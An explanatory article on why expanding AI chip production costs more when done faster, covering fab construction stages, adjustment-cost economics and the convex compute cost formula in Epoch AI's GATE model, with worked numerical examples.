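# Adjustment costs and build times in expanding chip production

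## What expanding chip production involves

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. Chipmakers produce chips in factories called fabs (short for fabrication plants). To expand production, a firm has to build more fabs or add machines to the ones it owns, and both take a lot of time and money. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, a single advanced fab costs more than $10 billion, and an industry rule of thumb called Rock's law holds that the cost of a new fab doubles every four years. Within limits, a firm can pay extra to add capacity sooner. Economists who study artificial intelligence want to know how much extra, because AI systems run on specialised chips, and the world can add those chips only as fast as the fabs and the plants around them can produce them.

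### One AI chip, from wafer to data centre

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes what happens to the wafer in the fab. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, which works like a stencil. They develop the coating, etch the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and wash the coating off. Then they add the next layer and repeat the process, through hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries a grid of finished circuits.

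Most wafers then go to a different plant, where machines cut them into rectangular chips, called dies, and test each one. Contamination or a faulty tool will have ruined some of them. The share that works, called the yield, greatly affects the cost per working die, because a fab spends about the same on a wafer however many of its dies work.

The logic die does the calculating and needs memory close by to supply it with data fast enough. That memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacked memory chips and is made in a separate fab. Advanced packaging joins the two. Most leading AI chips depend on a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, with much denser connections than ordinary packaging allows. Nvidia's H100, the company's most advanced chip of 2024, has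 one processor with six memory stacks around it.

Very few firms do this work. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, fabricates the logic wafers for the leading American designers and also packages their chips, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. A shortage of logic wafers, memory or packaging can hold back the finished chip, so expanding AI chip production means expanding several industries together. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before, and that memory made up about two-thirds of the cost by the end of 2025.

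The packaged chip goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server, the servers into racks, and the racks into a data centre with its own power supply and cooling. In a report whose main findings appear in EMSNow's *Powering AI*, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Deloitte counted over 4,500 packaged chips in one AI server rack and attributed more than half of the capital cost of an AI data centre to chips. Even by the chip industry's own estimate, then, a large part of the cost is for things that fabs don't produce.

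Adding plant capacity takes years, but a chip moves through existing plants in weeks. When Epoch AI traces a chip sale back to its components, it assumes that the logic wafer entered the process 12 weeks before the sale and the memory and packaging 8 weeks before.

### The stages of adding capacity

Fab capacity is the number of wafers that a fab, a firm or the whole industry can start per month. A firm that wants more capacity but has no room left in its existing buildings first needs a new site. According to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the site must have a large plot on seismically quiet ground, a skilled workforce, good transport links, nearby suppliers, and dependable water and electricity. By some estimates, a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day. Vibration from a nearby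 motorway or railway can rule out a site. Chipmakers often buy more land than they need at first so that they can expand later without finding another site.

The next step is to obtain permits. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 report by the president's science advisers, which found that permitting in the United States could take 12 to 18 months for a larger fab. Published construction times, including VerWey's, often leave out this period, so a quoted build time means little unless the reader knows which stage it is measured from.

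Construction itself covers the outer building, or shell, and the cleanroom inside it, a hall where filters keep the air almost free of dust. According to figures in Semiconductor Digest from Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, a company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, a large new fab costs over $20 billion, of which the facility accounts for $4–6 billion. Most of the rest goes on machines, which the industry calls tools. The cleanroom can cover 40,000 square metres and hold 2,000 of them.

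Tool installation follows. Some of the machines are enormous. VerWey cites ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, as saying that one of its extreme-ultraviolet systems travels in 40 freight containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Fitters then connect every tool to power, gases, chemicals and water, with an average of 50 connections per tool on Blaschitz's figures.

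Once a fab's tools are working, its engineers must still qualify the process before the fab can sell chips. They run trial wafers until the results repeatedly meet the specification, and customers usually want to test the chips too. During the ramp that follows, the fab increases both the number of wafers it starts and the share of good dies on each. Early wafers cost as much to process as later ones but yield fewer good chips.

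In April 2026, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts", according to SemiWiki. Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's national news agency, reported the second period as the time needed to begin mass production. That is a more pessimistic reading, because a fab sells some chips while it ramps up but hardly any before mass production begins.

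TSMC's site in Arizona has fabs at several stages of development. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that the first fab had begun commercial production at the end of 2024, that work on the third had started, and that the company was applying for a permit for the fourth. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's quarterly results call, reported that by October 2026 the second fab's building was finished, its tools were being installed, and volume production was due in the third quarter of 2027.

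### Stocks, flows and the cost of the last unit

Discussing the cost of expanding quickly requires a few terms from economics. A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, such as the fab capacity a firm has today. A flow is a quantity per period, such as the capacity it adds in a year. Depreciation is the part of the stock that wears out or becomes too old to be worth running. Gross investment is everything the firm adds, and net investment is gross investment minus depreciation.

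Suppose a firm's fabs can start 200,000 wafers a month, and a tenth of this capacity wears out each year. During the year the firm opens a $20 billion fab that can start 50,000 wafers a month. (The price follows Blaschitz, and the other numbers are invented.) The firm's gross investment is 50,000 wafers a month. It loses 20,000 to depreciation, so its net investment is 30,000 and it ends the year with a capacity of 230,000. Its addition rate, which is new capacity as a share of existing capacity before subtracting wear, is 25%.

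Industry figures usually show only the net change in capacity. SEMI, the chip-equipment trade association, forecast that the world's advanced fabs would be able to start 982,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 1.16 million in 2026, a net rise of about 18%. The gross addition would be larger by the amount of old capacity that closed or moved to other work.

The new fab costs $20 billion, an average of $400,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity. Suppose the firm instead needs 60,000 wafers of monthly capacity in the same year, and the hurry raises the total to $26 billion. The average cost rises only slightly, to about $433,000, but the last 10,000 wafers of capacity add $6 billion, or $600,000 each. Economists call this the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. It is the figure that matters to a firm deciding whether to go faster still, because the average understates the cost of going faster.

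### What an adjustment cost is

Anyone who has paid a builder extra to finish sooner has paid an adjustment cost. Suppose a builder quotes $200,000 to build a house extension in twelve months, but the family wants it in six. The builder can do that by bringing in a second crew, paying overtime and ordering materials at short notice, and asks for $260,000. The extension is the same, so the additional $60,000 buys only time. To finish in three months, the same builder might ask for $500,000 or refuse the job.

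An adjustment cost is the extra cost of changing a stock of capital quickly, beyond the ordinary price of the new units. In the fab example, 60,000 units at the ordinary price of $400,000 each would have cost $24 billion. The firm paid $26 billion, so its adjustment cost was $2 billion. Under the builder's prices, each further cut in the schedule costs more than the one before. Most economic models assume that adjustment costs are convex in this way.

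### Why economists of AI care

The compute stock is all the AI chips installed in the world, measured by the number of calculations they can do in a year. AI developers use it for training, which fits a model to data and takes a great deal of computation once, and for inference, which runs the finished model and takes some computation with every use. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, more compute for training widens the range of tasks in the economy that AI can do, and more compute for inference raises the number of copies that can work on those tasks at once. Any limit on how fast the stock can grow therefore also limits how fast training and deployment can grow.

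*GATE* uses a price of about $30,000 for one H100. A company that orders a few more pays roughly the same for each, because its order is too small to strain any factory. But if all buyers together want far more chips this year than last, somebody must first build or enlarge the fabs, memory lines and packaging plants that make them. *GATE* therefore lets the cost of new compute rise more than proportionally with the speed at which the stock of compute grows. Its formula has an exponent for how steeply the cost climbs and a timescale for when the climb begins.

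*GATE* cites estimates that the stock of compute hardware depreciates by around 30% a year, partly because hardware fails and partly because newer chips make old ones uncompetitive. At that rate, the world has to install new chips equal to 30% of the stock every year to keep it constant, and about 130% to double it in a year.

AI can also become more capable through better algorithms. *GATE* includes these and cites studies in which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months. Such gains apply at once to every installed chip, so AI could keep improving for some time without new fabs, whereas an improved chip design adds nothing until the chips are manufactured. How much a limit on chip production would slow AI therefore depends on how far better software can make up for it. *GATE* omits some other inputs, including the supply of training data.

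Chipmakers are already rushing to build. In June 2026, Wei told journalists that customers wanted more than TSMC could supply and that the company was speeding up its expansion (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). TSMC spent about $40 billion on plant and equipment in 2025 and budgeted $60–64 billion for 2026 (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*). That is an increase of about half, while SEMI forecast an 18% rise in advanced capacity for the same year. The gap doesn't show how much more a unit of capacity costs if it has to be ready sooner, because much of the money pays for fabs that will open in 2027 or later, some of it pays for packaging plants, and newer generations of fab cost more at any speed.

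## Why building faster costs more per unit

Economists expect a fab to cost more when it is built faster, as the house extension did, because the inputs are scarce. Each premise of this argument holds under some conditions but not others.

### The argument from scarce inputs

The first premise is that building a fab takes some inputs that are hard to replace. These include extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes, and crews that know how to connect them to power and gas lines. Concrete is not one of these inputs, because a chipmaker buys only a tiny share of the concrete a country pours.

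The second premise is that the supply of these inputs hardly grows in the short run. Crews need training, and ASML can't build many more machines until it and its suppliers have expanded their plants. Economists use "short run" for any period too brief to add more of an input, so an input that is fixed over six months can be plentiful over five years.

The third premise is that buyers who can't wait either outbid one another for the scarce input or use a worse substitute, such as tired workers on a night shift. Buyers take the cheapest sources first, so the marginal cost of fab capacity rises with the amount the industry tries to add in a year.

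Suppose a region has 100 expert crews, each of which fits out one section of cleanroom a year at a cost of $10 million. (These numbers are invented.) If chipmakers want 100 sections in a year, the work costs $1 billion. If they want 120, the crews have to work nights and weekends, and the last 20 sections cost $15 million each, for a total of $1.3 billion. If they want 150, they also have to hire ordinary electricians for the last 30. Because the electricians work slowly and make mistakes, those sections cost $25 million each, and the total reaches $2.05 billion, about twice the cost of 100 sections.

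Below 100 sections, though, there is no premium for speed. The argument therefore holds only if the expansion is large compared with the supply of the scarce input. A firm that adds one modest fab in a quiet year may face a flat cost per unit. The argument also implies only that marginal cost rises, and measurement is needed to determine how steeply.

Some American evidence supports the third premise. House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017), in *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, used data on 30 types of equipment and 20 types of building from 1959 to 2009 to estimate the effects of tax subsidies for investment. For each percentage point of subsidy, domestic equipment makers raised their output by a little over 1%. Their employment and hours rose by less, and their measured productivity rose by about a third of a percent. House and colleagues infer that these firms drew on inputs that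 the statistics miss, such as harder work by the same staff. One would expect harder work at firms that can't hire specialists quickly. It also means that a firm with some slack can produce more for a while without paying much extra.

### Costs inside the firm and prices outside it

Expanding quickly can create two kinds of cost, which economists still call by the names Mussa (1977) gave them in *External and internal adjustment costs*. Internal adjustment costs arise within the expanding firm. External adjustment costs arise among its suppliers, and the expanding firm pays them through higher prices for machines and buildings.

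Overtime is an internal cost, as is the output a chipmaker loses when it takes engineers off a working line to set up a new one. Chetty and Heckman (2023), in *Internal Adjustment Costs of Firm-Specific Factors*, describe a firm with two parts. One adapts the capital the firm buys, and the other uses it to make the product. Outsiders usually see only combined figures for the two parts. A firm that is adapting new machines therefore looks inefficient, even when the investment is sensible, because many of its staff aren't yet producing anything it can sell.

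Poor early yield is only partly an adjustment cost. Even a fab built at a normal pace has low yield while it ramps up production, and that waste is part of the ordinary cost of a fab. The adjustment cost is the extra waste caused by rushing, for example when a firm opens two fabs at once and has to split its experienced engineers between them.

External costs arise when many firms expand at once, however well each firm organises its own expansion. If every chipmaker orders machines in the same year, the machine makers have to run night shifts and hire less skilled people, which raises the price even for a chipmaker with a modest order. A comparison between firms in the same year would miss this cost, since all of them pay it.

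### What tax credits did to the price of equipment

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the price of a new machine from its tax bill. The credit gives firms a reason to buy more machines but doesn't make the machines harder to produce, so if prices rise after the government introduces one, the likely reason is that makers need a higher price to supply more. Goolsbee (1997), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, applied this idea to American data from 1962 to 1988. A 10% credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7.0%, and the effect lasted several years. On a $100 million machine, the buyer would gain a credit of about $10 million but pay the maker $3.5–7 million more.

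Prices rose most for equipment with long order backlogs and little competition from imports, and the wages of the workers who made it rose too. Goolsbee put the short-run supply elasticity at around 1, which means buyers have to pay about 1% more per unit to get 1% more equipment. If that held for large changes, doubling the output of equipment would double its price.

Later researchers mostly disagreed with Goolsbee. Whelan (1999) argued that changes in the tax rules had happened to coincide with changes in equipment makers' costs. Once he controlled for those costs, he found no relationship between tax incentives and equipment prices. House and colleagues reproduced Goolsbee's result with his original data and years, but the price effect shrank to roughly zero when they used revised data and a longer period.

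Trade accounts for much of this. American imports of capital equipment equaled less than 5% of the country's equipment investment in 1967 and more than 50% by 2015. House and colleagues estimate that about half of the extra equipment firms buy in response to a subsidy comes from abroad. Hassett and Hubbard (1998), in *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?*, likewise concluded that most countries, probably including the United States, can buy more capital goods without raising the price much.

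But a single country can import what its own factories can't make in time, whereas there is no outside supplier when all the buyers of AI chips expand at once. Buildings are a better comparison because they aren't imported either. House and colleagues found that the price of business structures rose with subsidies, although the size of the rise varied a good deal with the statistical method. Lithography machines also resemble the equipment for which Goolsbee found the largest effect, in having long backlogs and no rival source. The evidence of flat supply therefore has little bearing on a worldwide expansion of chip production. Goolsbee's elasticity of 1 isn't a reliable estimate for it either, given how poorly that figure held up with better data.

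### Scarcity rent, and what a planner would count

Machine prices can rise because the machines cost more to make, or only because suppliers can charge more. Suppose a chipmaker normally pays $100 million for a machine that costs its supplier $80 million to produce. In a boom, the chipmaker pays $140 million, and the supplier, now running night shifts, spends $95 million to produce it. The chipmaker also spends an extra $10 million on overtime and spoiled wafers to get the machine running sooner.

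The boom has cost the chipmaker $50 million. Of this, $10 million is an internal cost and $15 million is the machine maker's higher cost of production. The remaining $25 million is scarcity rent, which paid for no extra labor or material and transferred money from the chipmaker's shareholders to the machine maker's.

In a later essay on adjustment, Mussa uses a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for the whole economy. The planner maximises the present value of everything the economy will produce, and speeds up until the extra cost of going faster equals the benefit of adjusting sooner. The planner would count only $25 million of the chipmaker's $50 million, because the other $25 million is rent, which leaves the economy as a whole no poorer, but the chipmaker has to count all of it. A model that computes the best path for society should therefore use a lower cost of speed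 than a model that predicts what profit-seeking firms will do.

In the earlier example, if every crew can charge what the last one charges, the chipmakers pay $25 million for each of their 150 sections, or $3.75 billion, for work that costs $2.05 billion to do. The other $1.7 billion is rent on the cheaper sections. The last section still costs $25 million for both the planner and the chipmakers. When suppliers compete, then, prices are a good guide to the marginal cost of speed, but total spending overstates the total cost.

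Rent can also reflect a real loss elsewhere. If an AI chipmaker outbids a maker of car chips for a fully booked crew, the economy loses the car chips. A planner would count that loss as a cost, whatever the crew's fee. A model with only one kind of chip omits this loss.

### When only a few firms make the goods

Three economists have tried to measure how much of a rise in chip prices is cost and how much is profit. Bertolotti, Lanteri and Villa (2024), in *Investment-Goods Market Power and Capital Accumulation*, a Chicago Fed working paper that they revised in July 2026, model an economy that buys a vital part of its equipment from a few large producers, and they set the numbers to match semiconductor manufacturing. Each producer that makes a quantity q in a year has the cost

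c(q) = c₁q + ½c₂q²

The marginal cost is then c₁ + c₂q, which rises linearly with q. With their values, producing 10% more than normal raises marginal cost by about 3.5%, and doubling output raises it by about 35%. Goolsbee's elasticity would imply a much steeper increase.

Bertolotti and colleagues show that if equipment producers competed fully, the economy would behave just as it does in the standard model with convex adjustment costs. But their model has only three producers, and each charges a markup, which is the excess of the price over marginal cost. An economy that is short of equipment cuts its purchases only a little when the price rises, so the producers can charge more. When the stock of equipment is at half its long-run level, its price is about 35% above the long-run level and the markup is about 23%, compared with 16% in the long run. Both fall as the stock builds up. This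 looks like an adjustment cost to buyers because they pay the most while they are expanding fastest, but the markup is a transfer to the producers.

Bertolotti and colleagues also studied the boom that followed the 2020 recession. By 2023 the real price of semiconductors in the United States was 20% above its earlier trend. When they treat the episode entirely as a surge in demand, marginal cost rises by 18% and the markup by only about 2.5 percentage points. When they add a point beyond which raising output becomes very expensive, marginal cost rises by 14.5% and the markup by 5.6 points, so profit accounts for more than a quarter of the price rise. On this reading, most of the price rise was a real cost of production that a planner should count.

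That conclusion is weaker than it looks because Bertolotti and colleagues assume the convex cost function, so their model can't be evidence that costs are convex. They also choose the function's slope to match the profit margins of TSMC and Samsung, and they have no direct measurements of what faster production costs. To match both the rise in price and the rise in quantity, which peaked at 10.8% above trend, they have to assume that a separate shock raised producers' costs by 16.2% at every level of output. At a slope of 0.35, producing 10.8% more raises marginal cost by less than 4%. With that shock included, producing more explains only about a fifth of the price rise, and the shock explains the rest.

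The size of the markup also depends on the assumption that producers can't commit to future output. If they could, the long-run markup would be about 130%, and it would fall during a boom. Bertolotti and colleagues think the version without commitment fits the recent boom better. The costs in their model are for making more chips with a fixed number of producers. The cost of building fabs faster is a different quantity and may have a different slope.

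### Reasons the curve might flatten or fall

Chipmakers get better at making a chip as they make more of it, which could offset the extra cost of building faster. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied seven generations of DRAM, a common type of memory chip, from 1974 to 1992. They found an average learning rate of 20%, meaning the cost per chip fell by a fifth each time cumulative output doubled.

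Savings from learning depend on everything made so far, while the extra cost of building faster depends on how much a firm makes this year. In the Chicago Fed paper, doubling a year's output raises marginal cost by 35%. If a product is so new that doubling this year's output also doubles total output to date, a learning rate of 20% reduces that increase to about 8% (1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08). If firms have already made four years' worth, doubling this year's output raises the total from five years' worth to six. Learning then saves less than 6%, and marginal cost still rises by about 27%. The two estimates come from different products and decades, so this is only a rough indication. For marginal cost to fall as output rises, a brand-new product would need a learning rate above about 26%, or building faster would have to raise costs by less than in the Chicago Fed paper.

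Building fabs faster can also raise unit costs by limiting how much a firm learns from one fab before it builds the next. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, yields improve because people work deliberately on improving them, and some of what they learn is lost when the firm moves the process to another fab. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learns three times as much from a chip it makes as from one a rival makes. A firm that builds four fabs at once can't apply the lessons of each to the next, as it could if it built them one after another, and it has to spread its scarce yield engineers across all four.

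Economies of scale are another reason to expect the cost per unit to fall as a firm adds more capacity. Suppose a fab that starts 25,000 wafers a month costs $12 billion and one twice the size costs $20 billion (again, the numbers are invented). A firm that adds 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity this year pays $400,000 for each, while a firm that adds 25,000 pays $480,000. These savings end once each new fab has reached its most efficient size. After that, adding more capacity means building more fabs of the same size, which compete for the same crews and machines. The Conversable Economist describes a different advantage of size, which is that a chipmaker with many customers can keep its machines busy and spread its research costs over more chips. This lowers the average cost of a wafer but doesn't help the firm build its next fab sooner.

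Customers can also reduce the extra cost of building faster by paying in advance. A chipmaker has to commit tens of billions of dollars years before it knows how much customers will buy, and part of what it charges for extra capacity covers the risk that the capacity will stand idle. A customer who pays early takes over some of that risk. Early payment also gives the chipmaker notice, so it can order machines at the normal pace. Prepayment lowers the cost only if the money arrives before suppliers have to decide on the size of their own plants. If it arrives later, customers are bidding for a fixed supply, and their prepayments only determine who gets it.

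The last objection is that some costs of expanding are fixed. A firm that has to shut down a line to extend it loses the same output whether it adds five machines or fifty, and it may need a permit either way. It therefore does better to expand in one large burst than in several small steps, and over that range the cost per unit falls with speed. Economists have found such bursts in data on individual plants. They would partly cancel out across a large industry, where firms expand at different times, but much less among a handful of chipmakers all responding to the same AI boom. A large enough burst still runs into the limits on crews and machines, so fixed costs change the cost curve mostly at low speeds.

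### Newer fabs cost more at any speed

Fabs have also become more expensive because each generation of chips needs more complicated machines. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, the technology analyst Bajarin (2026) estimates that 50,000 wafers a month of capacity cost about $16 billion for TSMC's N5 process and will cost $28–30 billion for N2 and A16, its newest processes. The cost per wafer of monthly capacity therefore rises from $320,000 to between $560,000 and $600,000, an increase of at least 75% even for a firm that builds at the same slow pace throughout.

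These estimates come from a private cost model, and Bajarin himself trusts their direction more than their exact level. A rise of that size could easily be mistaken for an adjustment cost, because chipmakers have been moving to newer generations while rushing to expand. The cost per unit of capacity would have risen even if building faster added no cost. Rock's law is also limited as a guide to the cost of speed because it tracks the cost of whole fabs, and a fab can cost more simply because it is bigger. Isolating the cost of speed would require comparing fabs of the same generation and similar size that firms built at different speeds.

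The two effects can also interact. Bajarin says that chipmakers reused 60–70% of their equipment at the last major change of generation. Reuse makes new capacity cheap for a firm that converts old lines, but a firm that keeps its old lines and adds new ones has to buy nearly everything. The cost per unit would therefore jump when a firm moves from conversion to net growth, even if machine prices stayed the same. According to Bajarin, reuse is now collapsing because the newest transistors and power connections make much of the old equipment obsolete. Conversion then costs nearly as much as new construction, so the jump shrinks, but the cost per unit rises at every speed of expansion.

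## The convex cost function and its two parameters

GATE's formula for the cost of new compute has two parameters. The curvature exponent, χ (chi), sets how steeply the cost rises, and the adjustment timescale, a, sets when the rise begins.

### The formula and its symbols

The documentation that Epoch AI publishes for the model gives the formula as

I_Q = (Q / (χaH)) × ((a × I_q × H / Q + 1)^χ − 1)

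The symbols mean the following:

- Q is the compute stock, in calculations per year.
- H is hardware efficiency, the number of calculations per year that one dollar of new hardware can perform.
- I_q is what the year's new compute would cost at the ordinary price, with no hurry.
- I_Q is what the same compute costs once the hurry is paid for.
- χ is a pure number greater than 1.
- a is a number of years.

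Suppose, using an invented number, that the world's compute stock Q can do 10²⁹ calculations a year. GATE starts H at about 10¹⁸ calculations per year per dollar, roughly what an H100 offers at $30,000. Buying the whole stock again at ordinary prices would cost Q / H, or $100 billion. If the world wants to add compute that would ordinarily cost $50 billion, I_q is $50 billion and the addition rate x = I_q × H / Q is 0.5 a year.

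The formula becomes easier to read after dividing both sides by the value of the stock, Q/H:

spending ÷ value of the stock = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χa)

Subtracting 1 makes the cost zero when nothing is added, and dividing by χa makes the first unit cost the ordinary price. With GATE's default values, χ = 4 and a = 2 years, the example gives (2⁴ − 1)/8 = 1.875, so the world spends $187.5 billion to get $50 billion worth of compute.

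GATE subtracts depreciation separately, so at 30% depreciation an addition rate of 0.5 makes the stock grow at 20% a year.

H is measured in calculations, so the addition rate can rise without any new fabs. GATE assumes that hardware efficiency initially improves by 27.5% a year. At that pace, a fab that keeps making the same number of chips at the same price adds 27.5% more compute each year than the year before. Unless the stock has grown as fast, x rises and so does GATE's premium for speed, even though nobody has had to build anything faster.

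H is also supposed to be the efficiency a buyer gets when nothing is rushed, but GATE bases H's starting value on the price customers paid for an H100 during a boom. If the boom had already raised that price, the formula counts part of the premium twice. The size of that part is hard to estimate because nobody has observed the price of an H100 in a quiet market.

### The cost of the last unit

The cost multiple, m, is the cost of the last unit added divided by its cost when nothing is being rushed. It is the slope of the spending formula, meaning the extra spending that a small increase in x requires. Differentiating (1 + ax)^χ brings down a factor of χ from the exponent and a factor of a from inside the bracket. These cancel the χa underneath, which leaves

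m = (1 + ax)^(χ − 1)

Dividing total spending by x gives the average cost, again as a multiple of the ordinary price:

average cost = ((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

In the example, the last unit costs 2³ = 8 times the ordinary price and the average unit costs 3.75 times. If the ordinary price of an H100 is $30,000, the last one installed that year costs $240,000 and the average one $112,500.

When χ = 1, the exponent χ − 1 is zero and m is 1 at any speed. Spending equals x, a drops out, and there is no adjustment cost. When χ = 2, m is 1 + ax, which rises in a straight line, and multiplying out the spending formula gives

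spending ÷ value of the stock = x + ax²/2

The first term is the ordinary price of the new units, and the second is the adjustment cost, which grows with the square of the speed. Economists have long used this quadratic form. GATE also uses it for ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, where Epoch AI writes it as I_K = I_k + a_K × I_k² / (2K), with K for the capital stock and a_K for its timescale. Dividing by K gives the same expression, with a_K in place of a. GATE therefore uses one family of formulas for chips and ordinary capital and changes only the parameter values. When χ is above 2, the marginal cost curves upwards, so each equal increase in speed raises the price of the last unit by more than the previous increase did.

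This table shows what the formulas imply at a = 2 years.

| Addition rate x (per year) | Spending ÷ value of stock, χ = 4 | Cost multiple m, χ = 4 | Average cost, χ = 4 | Cost multiple m, χ = 2 | Average cost, χ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 8 | 3.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 27 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 78 | 125 | 39 | 5 | 3 |

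The choice between χ = 2 and χ = 4 makes a modest difference at an addition rate of 0.1, but at a rate of 1 the last unit costs three times the ordinary price with χ = 2 and 27 times with χ = 4.

The 0.3 row matches GATE's depreciation rate, so with the default values the world pays an average of 2.3 times the ordinary price just to keep its stock of compute from shrinking.

The cost of doubling the stock within a year depends on how growth is measured. In the formula, x is the rate of additions at a given moment. If the world adds compute at a rate of 1 throughout the year while 30% wears out, the stock grows continuously at 70% and ends the year almost exactly twice as large, so m is about 27. But GATE is solved numerically in one-year steps. If each step compares a year's additions with the stock at the start of the year, doubling takes an addition rate of 1.3, and m is 3.6³, or about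 47. Anyone comparing a real growth figure with the formula has to decide which of these two measures the figure corresponds to.

The gap between the cost of the last unit and the average cost widens as the expansion speeds up. At x = 2 the last unit costs 3.2 times as much as the average one, and at extreme speeds the ratio approaches χ. In GATE, a social planner makes the investment decisions and at x = 1 spends ten times the value of the stock. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, notes that a planner and a sufficiently complete set of markets would reach the same outcome, apart from research spillovers. But buyers in a competitive market all pay the price of the last unit, so they would pay 27 times the value of the stock, and 17 of the 27 would be scarcity rent. In the $100 billion example, the planner spends $1 trillion and market buyers would spend $2.7 trillion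 on the same chips. Comparing company spending figures directly with GATE's investment path would therefore be a mistake.

### What more money buys

The formula can also be turned round to show how much compute a given budget adds. Write s for spending as a multiple of the stock's value. Multiplying by χa, adding 1, taking the χ-th root, subtracting 1 and dividing by a gives

x = ((1 + χas)^(1/χ) − 1) / a

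With χ = 4 and a = 2, the root is a fourth root, so the effect of sixteen times the spending approaches a doubling of additions as spending becomes very large. If spending rises from 1,000 to 16,000 times the value of the stock, the addition rate x goes from 4.2 to 9.0, but nobody expects spending on that scale. The same sixteenfold increase raises x by a larger factor at lower speeds. From 10 to 160 times the value of the stock, x goes from 1 to about 2.5, and from a slow start at x = 0.1, it rises to 0.53, more than five times as fast. With χ = 2, a sixteenfold increase in spending at extreme speeds would quadruple the additions.

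The function puts no limit on how quickly compute can grow, since a larger budget always buys more, however bad the terms. Compute also arrives as soon as the money is spent. Epoch AI describes *a* as a measure of how quickly investments can be converted into compute capital, but in the formula a larger *a* makes compute more expensive without delaying it. It is therefore unclear whether the time it takes to build a fab can be used to set *a*, because the two quantities have the same unit but measure different things.

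### The supply elasticity that the formula implies

Empirical work on investment often reports a supply elasticity, so it helps to translate the two parameters into one. Suppose suppliers charge what the last unit costs them. The price is then proportional to m, and a 1% increase in x raises it by

(χ − 1) × ax / (1 + ax) per cent

The supply elasticity is the reciprocal:

elasticity = (1 + ax) / ((χ − 1)ax)

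When the addition rate x is near zero, ax is also close to zero and the elasticity is very large. As x grows, the elasticity falls towards 1/(χ − 1). With a = 2 and χ = 4, it is 2 at an addition rate of 0.1, 0.67 at 0.5 and 0.5 at 1, and its limit is one third. With χ = 2, it is 6, 2 and 1.5 at the same rates, and its limit is 1.

That floor makes χ testable. Under quadratic costs (χ = 2), a 1% rise in price always increases supply by more than 1%, whatever the value of a. Choosing χ above 2 implies that at some speed supply responds less than proportionally to price. At χ = 4 and very high speeds, doubling additions requires a price eight times as high.

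At an addition rate of 0.25, GATE's default values imply an elasticity of about 1, which matches Goolsbee's estimate for American equipment. The match means little, since later work with better data overturned much of his finding, but it shows that GATE's curve isn't outlandish at moderate speeds. Its unusual predictions are for higher speeds.

### How the two parameters work together

The timescale a enters the cost multiple only through the product ax, so doubling a halves the speed at which each cost multiple occurs. For example, the last unit costs eight times the ordinary price at x = 0.5 when a is 2 years, and at x = 0.25 when a is 4 years. Changing the exponent alters the shape of the curve in a way that changing a cannot.

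At low addition rates, however, the cost multiple is nearly linear. When ax is small, m is approximately 1 + (χ − 1)ax, so only the product of χ − 1 and a matters. GATE's default values give a product of 6, as do χ = 3 with a = 3 years and χ = 2 with a = 6 years. The cost multiples for these three pairs are all about 1.12 at an addition rate of 0.02, but they are 1.73, 1.69 and 1.6 at a rate of 0.1, and 27, 16 and 7 at a rate of 1. The three pairs would therefore be hard to tell apart using only data from decades of slow growth, yet their estimates of what a boom costs could differ about fourfold.

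GATE describes a as the parameter whose reciprocal is the rate at which the stock can grow before adjustment costs become significant. A timescale of 2 years puts that rate at 50% a year. This description is fair for quadratic costs, where the last unit costs twice the ordinary price at x = 1/a. But GATE applies it to a much steeper curve without adjusting the number. The multiple at x = 1/a is 2^(χ − 1), so at χ = 4 the last unit costs 8 times the ordinary price, and the average cost has nearly quadrupled. Under the default values, the last unit already costs twice the ordinary price at an addition rate of 13% a year, so by any normal reading adjustment costs become significant long before 50% a year.

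### Where the default values come from

GATE sets the exponent for chips to 4 by default, compared with 2 for ordinary capital, and lets users choose between 3 and 5. The stated reason is that AI chips depend on an intricate supply chain with advanced technologies and materials, which makes supply highly inelastic. Buyers may have to pay unusually large premiums to expand faster than the normal build times for fabs, data centres and lithography machines allow.

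This is a judgement that isn't based on any measurement of chip costs at different speeds. The reasoning is plausible, but at most it supports a higher exponent for chips than for ordinary capital, not a particular value such as 2.5 or 5. Even the higher exponent doesn't strictly follow, because a supply chain that is hard to expand could equally have quadratic costs and a longer timescale. A cautious modeller might prefer that option because it changes less.

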